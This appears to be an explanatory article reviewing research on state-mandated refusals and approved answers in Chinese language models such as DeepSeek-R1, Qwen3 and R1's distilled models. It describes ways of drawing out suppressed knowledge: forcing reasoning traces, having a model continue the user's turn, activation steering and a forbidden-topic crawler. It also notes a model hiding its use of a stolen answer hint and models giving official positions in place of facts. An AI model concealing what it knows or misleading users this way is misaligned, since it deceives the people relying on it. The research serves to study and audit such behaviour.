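# What politically mandated refusals show about how deep fine-tuned behaviour goes

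## Why state-mandated refusals are a test of fine-tuning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn most of what they know from vast amounts of text. Developers then train them further, a step called fine-tuning, to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions helpfully and refusing to help build a bomb. Chinese law also requires companies that offer these services to the public to keep certain political content out of the answers, and the companies train their models accordingly. Many of these models are free to download, so outside researchers can examine their inner workings and test how deeply the political training has changed them. The findings are relevant outside China because developers elsewhere fine-tune their models in much the same way.

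In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, how policies in Xinjiang had affected the traditions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of that region. Qwen3 answered that the Chinese government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" those traditions, and that minorities there can celebrate their festivals. The researchers put the same question to GPT-4.1-mini, from the American company OpenAI, and drew a list of facts from its replies. Qwen3's answer is untruthful by that list.

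However, Qwen3 retained facts about the Uyghurs that its training kept out of its first reply. Over repeated attempts, it sometimes answers questions about them correctly. When the researchers had it continue the user's side of the conversation instead of its own, it wrote that China had allegedly restricted the Uyghur language in schools and replaced it with Mandarin.

### How a model learns to refuse

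A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text using a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a large share of the public internet and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. It gets that habit from post-training, which is all the training that follows. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two steps of post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning to make answers more likely if they score well by the developer's standards and less likely if they score badly.

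Post-training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate list of rules that someone could read or switch off. Nobody can tell by looking at the parameters whether the model has lost a fact or has only learned not to mention it, so finding out requires experiments.

A refusal is an answer that openly declines the request. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, refuses to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed the protests of 1989: "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) prints this refusal beside R1's reply to a question about the background of Taiwan's independence movement. That reply calls Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and looks forward to reunification under the Communist Party. This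 is an approved answer, a fluent reply that gives the official position, or leaves out or denies established facts, without refusing. The term mandated avoidance covers refusals, approved answers and deflections that a model has learned for topics a state restricts.

### What the Chinese rules require

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refuse questions about political figures when the user writes in Russian. China is the better case to study because it has detailed written rules and many capable models that anyone can download.

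The main rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. The same sentence also bars the promotion of terrorism, obscenity and false information, so it combines political restrictions with some ordinary safety rules. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with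 the state. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, counts 611 services that had registered by November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 in an announcement of 13 May 2026.

Article 2 limits these requirements to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore don't require a model running on a private computer in Boston to avoid the subject of Tiananmen. If it does so anyway, the most likely reason is that the developer prepared the model for the Chinese market and then released the same model abroad.

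Article 4 names forbidden content but doesn't set a pass mark. The State Administration for Market Regulation set one in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a technical standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it include DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud division and MiniMax, all of which have released downloadable models or belong to groups that have. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, the first eight of which closely follow Article 4, and describes three tests of a model's answers.

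| What the assessor tests | Size of the question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | At least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing, so a company cannot meet it by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. The standard lists fine-tuning on safety data as one way to meet it. It also requires developers to drop any training source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

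The bank of questions that a model should *not* refuse covers China's political system, history, culture and heroes, among other subjects. A model that refuses every question mentioning China fails, so developers have a reason to train approved answers instead.

It is less certain how much the standard binds developers in practice. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory, and its English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. It also came into force after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the models used in much of the research. Developers had similar guidance earlier, since the standard builds on a technical document from February 2024. But the figures in the table are not evidence of what any company did when it trained those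 two models.

### Three places where avoidance can arise

A user who gets no straight answer about Tiananmen cannot tell why from the reply alone. The cause may be the text the model first learned from, its later training, or a filter on the company's servers.

Pretraining text influences a model before fine-tuning does. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of censorship have left gaps in what the Chinese-language internet holds about protests. Official accounts make up much of what remains. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large open training dataset, and matched 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents to material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These were 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, but the share was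 as high as 24 per cent among those that mention political leaders or institutions. They then gave an American model, Llama-2-13b, extra pretraining on such material. After 6,400 documents, a tiny amount for pretraining, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

Influence of this sort reaches models from every country. In blind comparisons run by Waight and colleagues, human raters found commercial models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 75.3 per cent of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censored source text in every model tested. Such influence appears as a bias that is stronger in one language than another, or as a gap in knowledge, but it does not readily explain why a model would decline a question in a set phrase.

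Avoidance learned in post-training is stored in a model's parameters, so it remains when the model is downloaded. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. When users run such a model on their own machines, no company server filters its answers, so any refusals come from the parameters. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's avoidance is present in the version for local use as well as in the online chatbot. This rules out only the server's filters as the cause, since pretraining and post-training both shape the parameters. To tell those two apart, researchers have to rely on indirect signs. Stock wording, an abrupt change of manner on one topic, and facts that the model gives when the question is put differently all point to post-training. A fact that no method can bring out may never have been in the pretraining text.

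Filters are the easiest of the three to observe directly. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues studied them in five Chinese services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and Qwen. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with the help of experts on Chinese information controls, prepared each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every version five times. They recorded both the page a user would see and the data passing between server and browser. All five services blocked some incoming questions and some outgoing answers, and three also blocked after a web search had finished. In reply to a question about who leads China, Qwen's server sent a sentence naming Xi Jinping, which the page then replaced with a content warning. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14.

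Most services that blocked a question on arrival did so on every run. But in the 349 cases where a service removed its answer to a question at least once, it did so on all five runs in only 29. We would expect this from a filter that reacts to what the model writes, since the wording changes from run to run.

AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026, when the group asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and had begun to summarise official campaigns against "extreme feminism" when a one-line refusal replaced everything on the screen. The model was already answering when its text vanished, which indicates that the refusal came from a filter. A researcher who collects only the final state of a web page can easily attribute such a refusal to the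 model.

### A natural experiment, with gaps

In much of the earlier research on models that hide things, researchers had to train a model to keep a secret before testing ways to extract it. Casademunt and colleagues note that behaviour planted for a study may occupy an unusually narrow part of the model, and that a method may detect it for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. Chinese companies trained their models for release, under legal pressure, without trying to make them easy to study. Outsiders still know a good deal about what the training was meant to achieve.

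Researchers know which topics to test because the rules list categories, and archives of deleted material supply names and events. Naseh and colleagues took their topics from 1,965 articles that China Digital Times, an independent bilingual outlet, had saved after they disappeared from the Chinese internet.

They can also check the facts. Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set ten of those aside for tuning their methods. GPT-4.1-mini answered each of the other 90 questions 20 times. The researchers kept the claims that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the picture of Tank Man. Language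 models make mistakes, and this check would not catch an error that both American models share. Because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3 answers badly, its scores on them do not show how often it misleads people in general.

Matched questions control for ordinary caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, laid out a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the same request had Chinese city names. Fortune (2025) had found the same pattern in a small DeepSeek model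 on a laptop, which would discuss whether Donald Trump had done bad things but not whether Xi Jinping had.

A model that was merely timid about politics would not behave like this. However, Liu and colleagues found that four American models also refused more often when the setting was China (22.9 per cent, against almost nothing for the other settings), so sensitivity to China as a subject is not unique to Chinese developers' models, though it is far stronger in them. The researchers also counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so the 86.1 per cent may include refusals caused by filters as well as by training.

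Models from outside China serve as the comparison group, which is needed because a model can refuse a prompt about China on ordinary safety grounds. When Naseh and colleagues tested an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. For their own set, the researchers removed every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept those that R1 avoided, which left about 10,030. They call R1's avoidance of these prompts *local* censorship, to distinguish it from the *global* censorship that nearly all developers practise.

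Still, "natural experiment" is a generous name, because in a real one something close to chance decides who gets the treatment. Developers do not come under Chinese law at random, and Chinese and American models also differ in their data, design and markets. Liu and colleagues state that their study cannot identify regulation as the cause or determine which stage of training is responsible. Pan and Xu, who compared nine models, call their own evidence observational.

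Outsiders also do not have the political examples used to train the Chinese models, although the developers have released the parameters. They do not know how many examples there were or whether reinforcement learning was used, which makes it hard to judge how resistant the behaviour is to removal. Removing it with a thousand examples would be a striking result if it had taken a million to instil, but an unremarkable one if it had taken fifty.

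The law also doesn't determine how a given model will behave. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. GLM-5.3 Flash, also Chinese, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Findings about R1 or Qwen3 may not hold for other models, so each new release needs its own test.

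### What depth means

People often call a fine-tuned behaviour shallow or deep without saying what would count as either. Depth can stand for at least four things that researchers know how to measure:

- Whether the suppressed knowledge is gone. Researchers put the question in unusual forms, or read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and compare what they find with the checked facts.
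- What removal costs. Here the tests are further training on frank answers and direct edits to the model's internal computations. The price includes the examples and computing time, and also any ability that the model loses along the way.
- How many kinds of input trigger the behaviour. Researchers translate the questions, move them to another country, or replace them with tasks that have no political content on their face, such as writing computer code for a particular customer.
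- Whether the behaviour passes to derived models. The main test is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

The four measurements may not agree. A refusal could appear in every language and still disappear after a little more training. A model could also retain every fact it avoids stating, even if the avoidance is hard to remove. Refusals of dangerous requests also come from post-training, so the same measurements apply to them, but the comparison is limited because a question about history differs from a request for a weapon.

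## What DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces show

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers a question, it writes text called a reasoning trace. In the trace, it typically restates the request, states relevant facts and checks its steps. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can read the trace, which can reveal knowledge that the answer leaves out. If R1 mentions the killings of June 1989 in its trace and then declines to discuss them, its training has not erased that knowledge.

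Two 2025 studies of R1's traces on politically sensitive topics seem to contradict each other. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually wrote no trace. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found that it did write one, but that some of its answers left out what the trace had discussed.

### The questions R1 avoids

To build their set of about 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoids, Naseh and colleagues began with 96 categories, covering people, historical events and broader subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them. The researchers also searched two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million entries, for questions on the same subjects. Nearly 90 per cent of the final set came from Twitter and Reddit.

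On these prompts R1 closed its reasoning trace immediately after opening it, a pattern known as empty reasoning. It then gave an approved answer, like the reply about Taiwan quoted earlier, in 97.3 per cent of the 10,030 cases and refused in the other 2.7 per cent. A researcher who counted only refusals would have found fewer than 300 of these cases.

Because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 avoided, this set can't show how often R1 avoids sensitive questions in general. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and kept all 2,880. R1 avoided every question in 66 categories, and more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86. It avoided fewer in the rest, including 76.67 per cent of those about the Dalai Lama and 66.67 per cent of those about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a mass famine. R1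 must also have avoided at least 88 per cent of the original 1,164 GPT-4o questions, because roughly 1,030 of them made it into the final set.

R1 showed no sign of avoiding the same subjects when it summarised and translated the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics. Direct questions therefore seem to trigger the trained avoidance more than the subject itself does. But summarising and translating were also easier in one respect, because the text was in the prompt and R1 did not have to supply facts itself.

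### When DeepSeek added the behaviour

DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024, so any difference between the two must come from post-training. When Naseh and colleagues tested V3 on the 10,030 prompts, it gave approved answers to 12.92 per cent and refused 0.48 per cent. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen.

The gap between R1's 100 per cent and V3's 13 per cent is misleading, however, because the prompts were selected for R1's avoidance. Suppose two models each avoid half of a long list of questions, but not the same half. If we keep only the questions that one model avoided, that model scores 100 per cent and the other about 50, though both are equally restricted overall. A fair comparison needs questions chosen without reference to either model's behaviour, such as the set of 2,880. R1's high rate on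 that set shows that its avoidance isn't a product of the selection, but Naseh and colleagues gave V3 only the selected prompts. They also had to judge V3's approved answers by wording alone, because V3 writes no trace, while R1's empty reasoning gave them a second sign.

DeepSeek itself has published better evidence about the timing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes four stages of post-training:

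1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and logic.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 200,000 of these have nothing to do with reasoning, and DeepSeek took part of them from V3's training data.
4. More reinforcement learning, this time for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek trained a separate model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

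The finished R1 scored 63.7 per cent on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0 per cent. According to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the lower score is mainly due to R1's "tendency to refuse answering certain queries after safety RL" (reinforcement learning), and R1 could score over 70 per cent without that training.

This places at least some of R1's refusals in the last stage of training. DeepSeek's smaller models fit this account. They were trained on the same 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning, and they avoid very few of the 10,030 prompts (the next section examines them). But DeepSeek doesn't say that the refused questions were political. Its remark is also about refusals, whereas R1 mostly gave approved answers to the prompts in Naseh and colleagues' set. Those approved answers may have an earlier source, since V3 gives some too and R1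 learned from part of V3's data.

Two training details in the paper could also explain the empty reasoning. In the third stage, DeepSeek left out the reasoning for simple prompts such as "hello", so R1 saw examples of answers without reasoning. In the fourth, the safety score covered the trace as well as the answer, so a trace that recalled the Tiananmen killings might have lowered R1's score even if a bland answer followed. An empty trace avoided that risk. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because DeepSeek doesn't report that this happened. If it is right, R1 could have stopped reasoning about politics without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

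### Reasoning that the answer drops

Qiu and colleagues took 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one as a social issue in China. They sent the queries to the company's servers through DeepSeek's API. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

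Twelve of the 646 topics produced neither a trace nor an answer. For four, the server returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for eight it sent a blank reply. A filter seems to have blocked these topics. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes a filter in the company's official services. Software checks the user's words against a keyword list, V3 reviews any flagged conversation against a set of safety rules, and the system can then withdraw the reply. One of the rules requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations.

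For the other 634 topics R1 did write a trace, and every trace contained at least one of the topic's key terms. To find out whether the answers kept to the topic, the researchers split each topic into words and calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the trace) × 100

In an invented example, the topic is "Shanghai lockdown food shortages", which has four words. If the trace uses all four and the answer uses only "Shanghai", the score is 25. If the answer uses none of them and talks instead about the government's concern for public health, the score is 0.

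Seventy-two topics, about 11 per cent, scored 0. Most of them involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Specific events scored 0 more often than general themes. No topic about technology or the environment scored 0.

A score of 0 is fairly good evidence that R1 changed the subject, because it is hard to discuss a topic without using any of its words. A high score is much weaker evidence that R1 answered the question. Its reply about Taiwan's independence movement uses both "Taiwan" and "independence", so it would count as relevant by this measure even though it gives only the official position. R1 therefore probably withheld something in more than the 72 cases.

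The researchers also tried to estimate what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning. They gave each trace to V3 as a new prompt and compared V3's reply with R1's actual answer. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared only in V3's reply, which the researchers take as a sign of suppression. This evidence is weaker because V3 received the trace with no further instructions, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. The word most often missing from R1's answers was a Chinese term for "review" or "comment". Other common ones included "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which someone would also use when giving feedback on a draft.

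Answers also differ from traces on subjects unrelated to Chinese politics. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which the prompt claimed to reveal the correct answer from a stolen answer key. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B discussed this hint in its trace but typically answered with a single letter, without mentioning the hint. A gap between trace and answer therefore does not by itself establish political training, and much depends on the contrast with Qiu and colleagues' 20 comparison topics. None of the 20 scored 0, but if zeros were as common among them as among the sensitive topics (11 per cent), a sample that size would still contain none about one time in ten. The overall distribution of scores is stronger evidence, because scores were lower for the sensitive topics by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

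### Why the two studies disagree

| | Naseh and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,030 that R1 avoided, and 2,880 chosen without regard to its behaviour | 646 topics chosen without regard to its behaviour |
| Wording | Direct questions | Requests to comment on a social issue |
| Language | Mainly English | Chinese |
| Version of R1 | Open-weight release | DeepSeek's API |
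| Usual result | Empty reasoning, then an approved answer | A trace on the topic, then an answer that mentions it |

Prompt selection explains part of the difference. Naseh and colleagues treated empty reasoning as a sign of avoidance and kept only the prompts that R1 avoided, so the traces in their main set were bound to be empty. But R1 also avoided the great majority of the 2,880 questions they hadn't selected this way, while Qiu and colleagues found no empty traces among 634.

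Language is unlikely to explain the difference, because R1 still avoided nearly all of the 10,030 prompts when Naseh and colleagues translated them into Chinese. The high rates come from the full model, and the smaller, distilled versions scored far lower, so Qiu and colleagues are mistaken in proposing that the other team had tested distilled versions.

The choice of topics and the wording probably both matter. Qiu and colleagues' list includes milder subjects, such as education and the economy. Inviting R1 to comment also differs slightly from asking it a direct question, and its behaviour in the summarising and translation tests shows that the form of a request can make a large difference.

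The API may matter more. In its notes for people who run R1 themselves, DeepSeek warns that the model tends to skip its reasoning on "certain queries", which can hurt its performance, and recommends forcing it to begin a trace. If DeepSeek also does this on its own servers, the API would rarely or never return an empty trace, which matches what Qiu and colleagues observed. Neither study tested this, but running the 646 prompts on a downloaded copy, with and without the recommended step, would do so.

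### Making R1 reason first

Naseh and colleagues tried a version of that step on their own prompts. They made R1 begin its trace as it does for ordinary questions, and repeated this when the trace still came out empty. R1 then reasoned about and answered 97.86 per cent of the 10,030 prompts it had previously avoided.

R1's knowledge of many of these topics is intact. The researchers did not retrain it or give it any documents, so the facts in its answers came from what it had already learned. When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, for example, R1 traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and mentioned that he had founded the China Democracy Party and signed Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional government.

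The figure of 97.86 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of prompts that R1 answered frankly. The researchers looked for refusals and stock answers, so a reply that left out important facts could still count as a success if it didn't sound scripted. Their accuracy check only compared R1's answers with those of a retrained version, so it didn't measure how good either model's answers were. Qiu and colleagues' 72 cases also show that R1 can reason about a topic and then leave it out of its answer.

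The experiment also indicates that most of the avoidance on these prompts depends on the first few words of the reply. Each word a language model writes depends on everything before it. Once R1 has closed its trace on a political question, a stock answer is likely to follow. If the trace opens normally, R1 is likely to go on reasoning, and its answer will usually draw on that reasoning. Safety refusals also depend on the first few words, a weakness that a later section explains.

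The empty trace is only part of the cause. R1 writes one only after processing the question, so its internal computations must already distinguish sensitive questions from others. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that forcing an empty trace in a distilled version of R1 produced only three refusals on 100 harmless questions. An empty trace makes avoidance more likely mainly when the topic is also sensitive.

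Avoidance can also come later in the reply. Of the 215 prompts that R1 still didn't answer, it plainly refused 13. For the other 202, it wrote a full trace and then declined to answer. Naseh and colleagues print a similar example from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. In its trace on Tiananmen, the model begins with the student protests of April 1989, dates the crackdown to 3 and 4 June, and mentions that many people died. It then writes that it can't discuss politically sensitive topics, and its final answer gives no account of what happened.

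### Newer reasoning models

In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528. According to DeepSeek's notes, users no longer need to force the model to start reasoning. Its answers on political topics were no franker, though. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the first R1 had tended to withhold certain facts or dismiss them as "bias", while the new version replied with "clearly pre-packaged Party positions", such as a flat statement that Tibet is an inalienable part of China.

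Casademunt and colleagues put their 90 questions to R1-0528 and two more recent Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three wrote traces before answering, and each averaged below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Low scores are not surprising on questions picked because Qwen3-32B, an older model, answered them badly. Qwen3-32B itself provides better evidence because it can run with or without a trace, and turning its reasoning on made no significant difference to its honesty. Starting a trace got the first R1 to answer nearly all of the prompts it had avoided, but reasoning alone does little to improve these models' answers.

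The models still have much of the knowledge. Scores rose sharply when the researchers placed 16 unrelated factual questions, with correct answers, earlier in the conversation. R1-0528's traces often included a comment on these factual questions before the model answered the sensitive one, so the reasoning appears to influence whether it complies.

These scores rate the models' responses, so they don't measure how often the traces contained facts that the answers left out. Even if a trace lacked those facts, the model might still retain them. Scoring traces for safety, as DeepSeek did with R1, trains a model to keep unwanted content out of its reasoning as well as its answers. That training only partly worked on R1. HarmBench tests models with harmful requests and some requests for copyrighted text. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that the model, without its filters, had a HarmBench safety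 score of 58.0 when graders saw only the answers and 35.0 when they also saw the traces.

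## Whether the avoidance passes to DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. DeepSeek released it alongside six smaller models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made these by distillation, which means it trained them to imitate R1's reasoning.

If R1's distilled models avoid the same political questions as R1, mandated avoidance can spread to models whose original developers never put it there. Two of the six distilled models began as models from the American company Meta. Researchers disagree about whether the avoidance spread. One team found that the distilled models avoided at most 0.30 per cent of the prompts that R1 avoids. Another found that three of them skipped their reasoning on most politically sensitive prompts and refused 25 to 44 per cent of such prompts.

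### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek started four of the distilled models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek fine-tuned each of them two or three times over on the 804,745 examples from the third stage of R1's own post-training. About 395,000 of the examples were mathematics problems, 211,000 were programming tasks and 20,500 concerned science or logic. The other 177,812 were general examples, including creative writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and questions about the model itself. Any political examples were probably among these, but DeepSeek has not published a finer breakdown.

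The distilled models never learned from the finished R1, so the usual description of them as "distilled from R1" is slightly misleading. Their reasoning examples came from an unfinished R1 that had been through only its first round of reinforcement learning, and some of their general examples came from V3's data. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so any avoidance they show must come from these examples or from the models they started as.

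### Four studies with conflicting results

Naseh and colleagues gave all six distilled models the 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoids. The models avoided between 0.15 per cent (the 70-billion-parameter Llama model) and 0.30 per cent (the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model) of them, or about 15 to 30 prompts each. Most of the prompts they avoided concerned Tiananmen. The models almost never left their reasoning traces empty. In one typical case, a model filled its trace with a greeting that introduced it as DeepSeek-R1, then refused in exactly the words R1 uses.

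*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports far broader avoidance in the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. The researchers didn't test a list of topics drawn up in advance. They built a crawler, named after the programs that search engines use to follow links from page to page, which uses each forbidden topic it finds to look for more. It repeats three steps:

1. It opens the model's reasoning trace with a phrase that introduces a list of topics to avoid, lets the model continue, and keeps the first ten entries.
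2. It translates any Chinese entries into English and discards those that closely match earlier ones.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new topic, and then puts those requests to the model. If the model refuses to write or to answer at least half of them, the topic counts as forbidden and can start another round.

The third step is necessary because a model can invent a list of forbidden topics when pushed to produce one. To check the method, the researchers ran it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published the 36 topics in its safety training. The crawler recovered about 30 of them, and asking Tülu 3 directly what it refuses recovered 28. On the DeepSeek student, asking directly brought up none of the Chinese political topics, while the crawler found refusals in every China-related category that the researchers compared, including Taiwan and Tibet, protests,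 and the Covid-19 pandemic. The Llama model from which DeepSeek made this student refused none of those categories.

Some of the student's entries, such as content that could damage the image and interests of the Chinese nation, resemble Article 4 of China's Interim Measures. The resemblance is only suggestive, since a model's pretraining data could have included text about the rules.

The researchers also examined 300 of the student's responses, half of them refusals. The reasoning trace was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals, but only 60 per cent of the responses with empty traces were refusals. This implies that about 96 of the 150 other responses also had empty traces. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions. Others were longer and followed the Communist Party's position, so a count of refusals alone would have missed them.

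The distilled Qwen models behave similarly. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three of them on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and recorded how often a model skipped its reasoning.

| Student | Prompts | Reasoning skipped | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Sensitive | 59.8% | 25.0% |
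| | Harmful | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| | Harmless | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Sensitive | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| | Harmful | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| | Harmless | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| | Harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% |
| | Harmless | 1.6% | 1.8% |

All three distilled models refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful requests. On a further 33 to 44 per cent of these prompts, they answered without reasoning first, and the answers often stayed close to the Chinese government's position.

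In the 7-billion-parameter student, Cyberey and Evans also found a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model skips its reasoning (a later section explains how researchers compute such directions). Steering along this direction made the student more likely to skip its reasoning, and steering against it had the opposite effect. When they steered against it, the student produced information that its usual answers left out, including an explanation of why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China that mentioned political suppression and government censorship.

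The student's answers about Taiwan are harder to interpret. It upheld the One-China principle without steering, acknowledged that the matter is complex with moderate steering, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation with stronger steering. Taiwan's status is disputed, so strong steering may have replaced one slant with another.

The remaining evidence is a footnote by Casademunt and colleagues, who considered studying the 70-billion-parameter Llama student but dropped it because it stated falsehoods significantly less often than R1. They suggest this could be because DeepSeek had distilled R1 into a Llama model without such restrictions. They don't give the rate, and the finding is compatible with the crawler's results, because a refusal contains no false statement about history and a student that often refuses can therefore also state few falsehoods.

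### Whether an empty trace causes refusals

In the Llama student, refusals nearly always come with empty traces, but the sensitive topic might cause both. In the test mentioned earlier, forcing empty traces on 100 harmless questions led to only three refusals, which suggests that an empty trace has at most a small effect on whether the model refuses.

The researchers behind *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* also looked for a subtler effect in the model's logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next word. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. At the point where the answer begins, the researchers compared "Sorry", a common first word in the student's refusals, with "Okay":

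d = logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay"

S = d after an empty trace ÷ d after a normal trace

They obtained S = 3.43 ± 1.21. Because S is greater than 1, they conclude that an empty trace makes refusal more likely, even on harmless questions.

That conclusion holds only if d is positive after a normal trace, because a ratio of 3.43 can mean that the odds of "Sorry" against "Okay" either rise or fall after an empty one. If d is 1 after a normal trace, it is 3.43 after an empty one, and the odds rise from about 2.7 to about 31. If d is −1 after a normal trace, it is −3.43 after an empty one, and the odds fall from about 0.37 to about 0.03.

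The paper doesn't give the sign of d. The student answered these questions without trouble, so we might expect "Sorry" to have the lower logit. That would make d negative and reverse the conclusion. But d could also be positive, because an answer about vaccines or volcanoes is unlikely to begin with "Okay" either. Subtracting one value of d from the other, instead of dividing, would show which way the odds moved. Without that difference, the ratio doesn't support the researchers' reading.

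### Why the results conflict

Different definitions of avoidance explain little of the conflict between the two studies. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers, so they may have missed answers that followed a full reasoning trace but left out important facts. But they would not have missed open refusals, which alone make up 25 to 44 per cent of the Qwen students' responses to sensitive prompts in the other study.

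The choice of prompts could matter more. Cyberey and Evans used two collections, one of which seems to be the set of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party that Naseh and colleagues had rejected because many asked for something harmful. Some of the distilled models' refusals may therefore be ordinary caution about harmful requests. That caution can't explain the empty reasoning traces, though, because the models skipped their reasoning on at most 5.1 per cent of the plainly harmful prompts.

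The language and wording of the crawler's test requests may have led it to find more refusals. The requests were in Chinese whenever the topic was in Chinese, and they were for help with a topic, whereas most of the 10,030 prompts were English questions from social media. The crawler also searches for refusals, so its output indicates which topics a model refuses but not how often an ordinary user would get a refusal.

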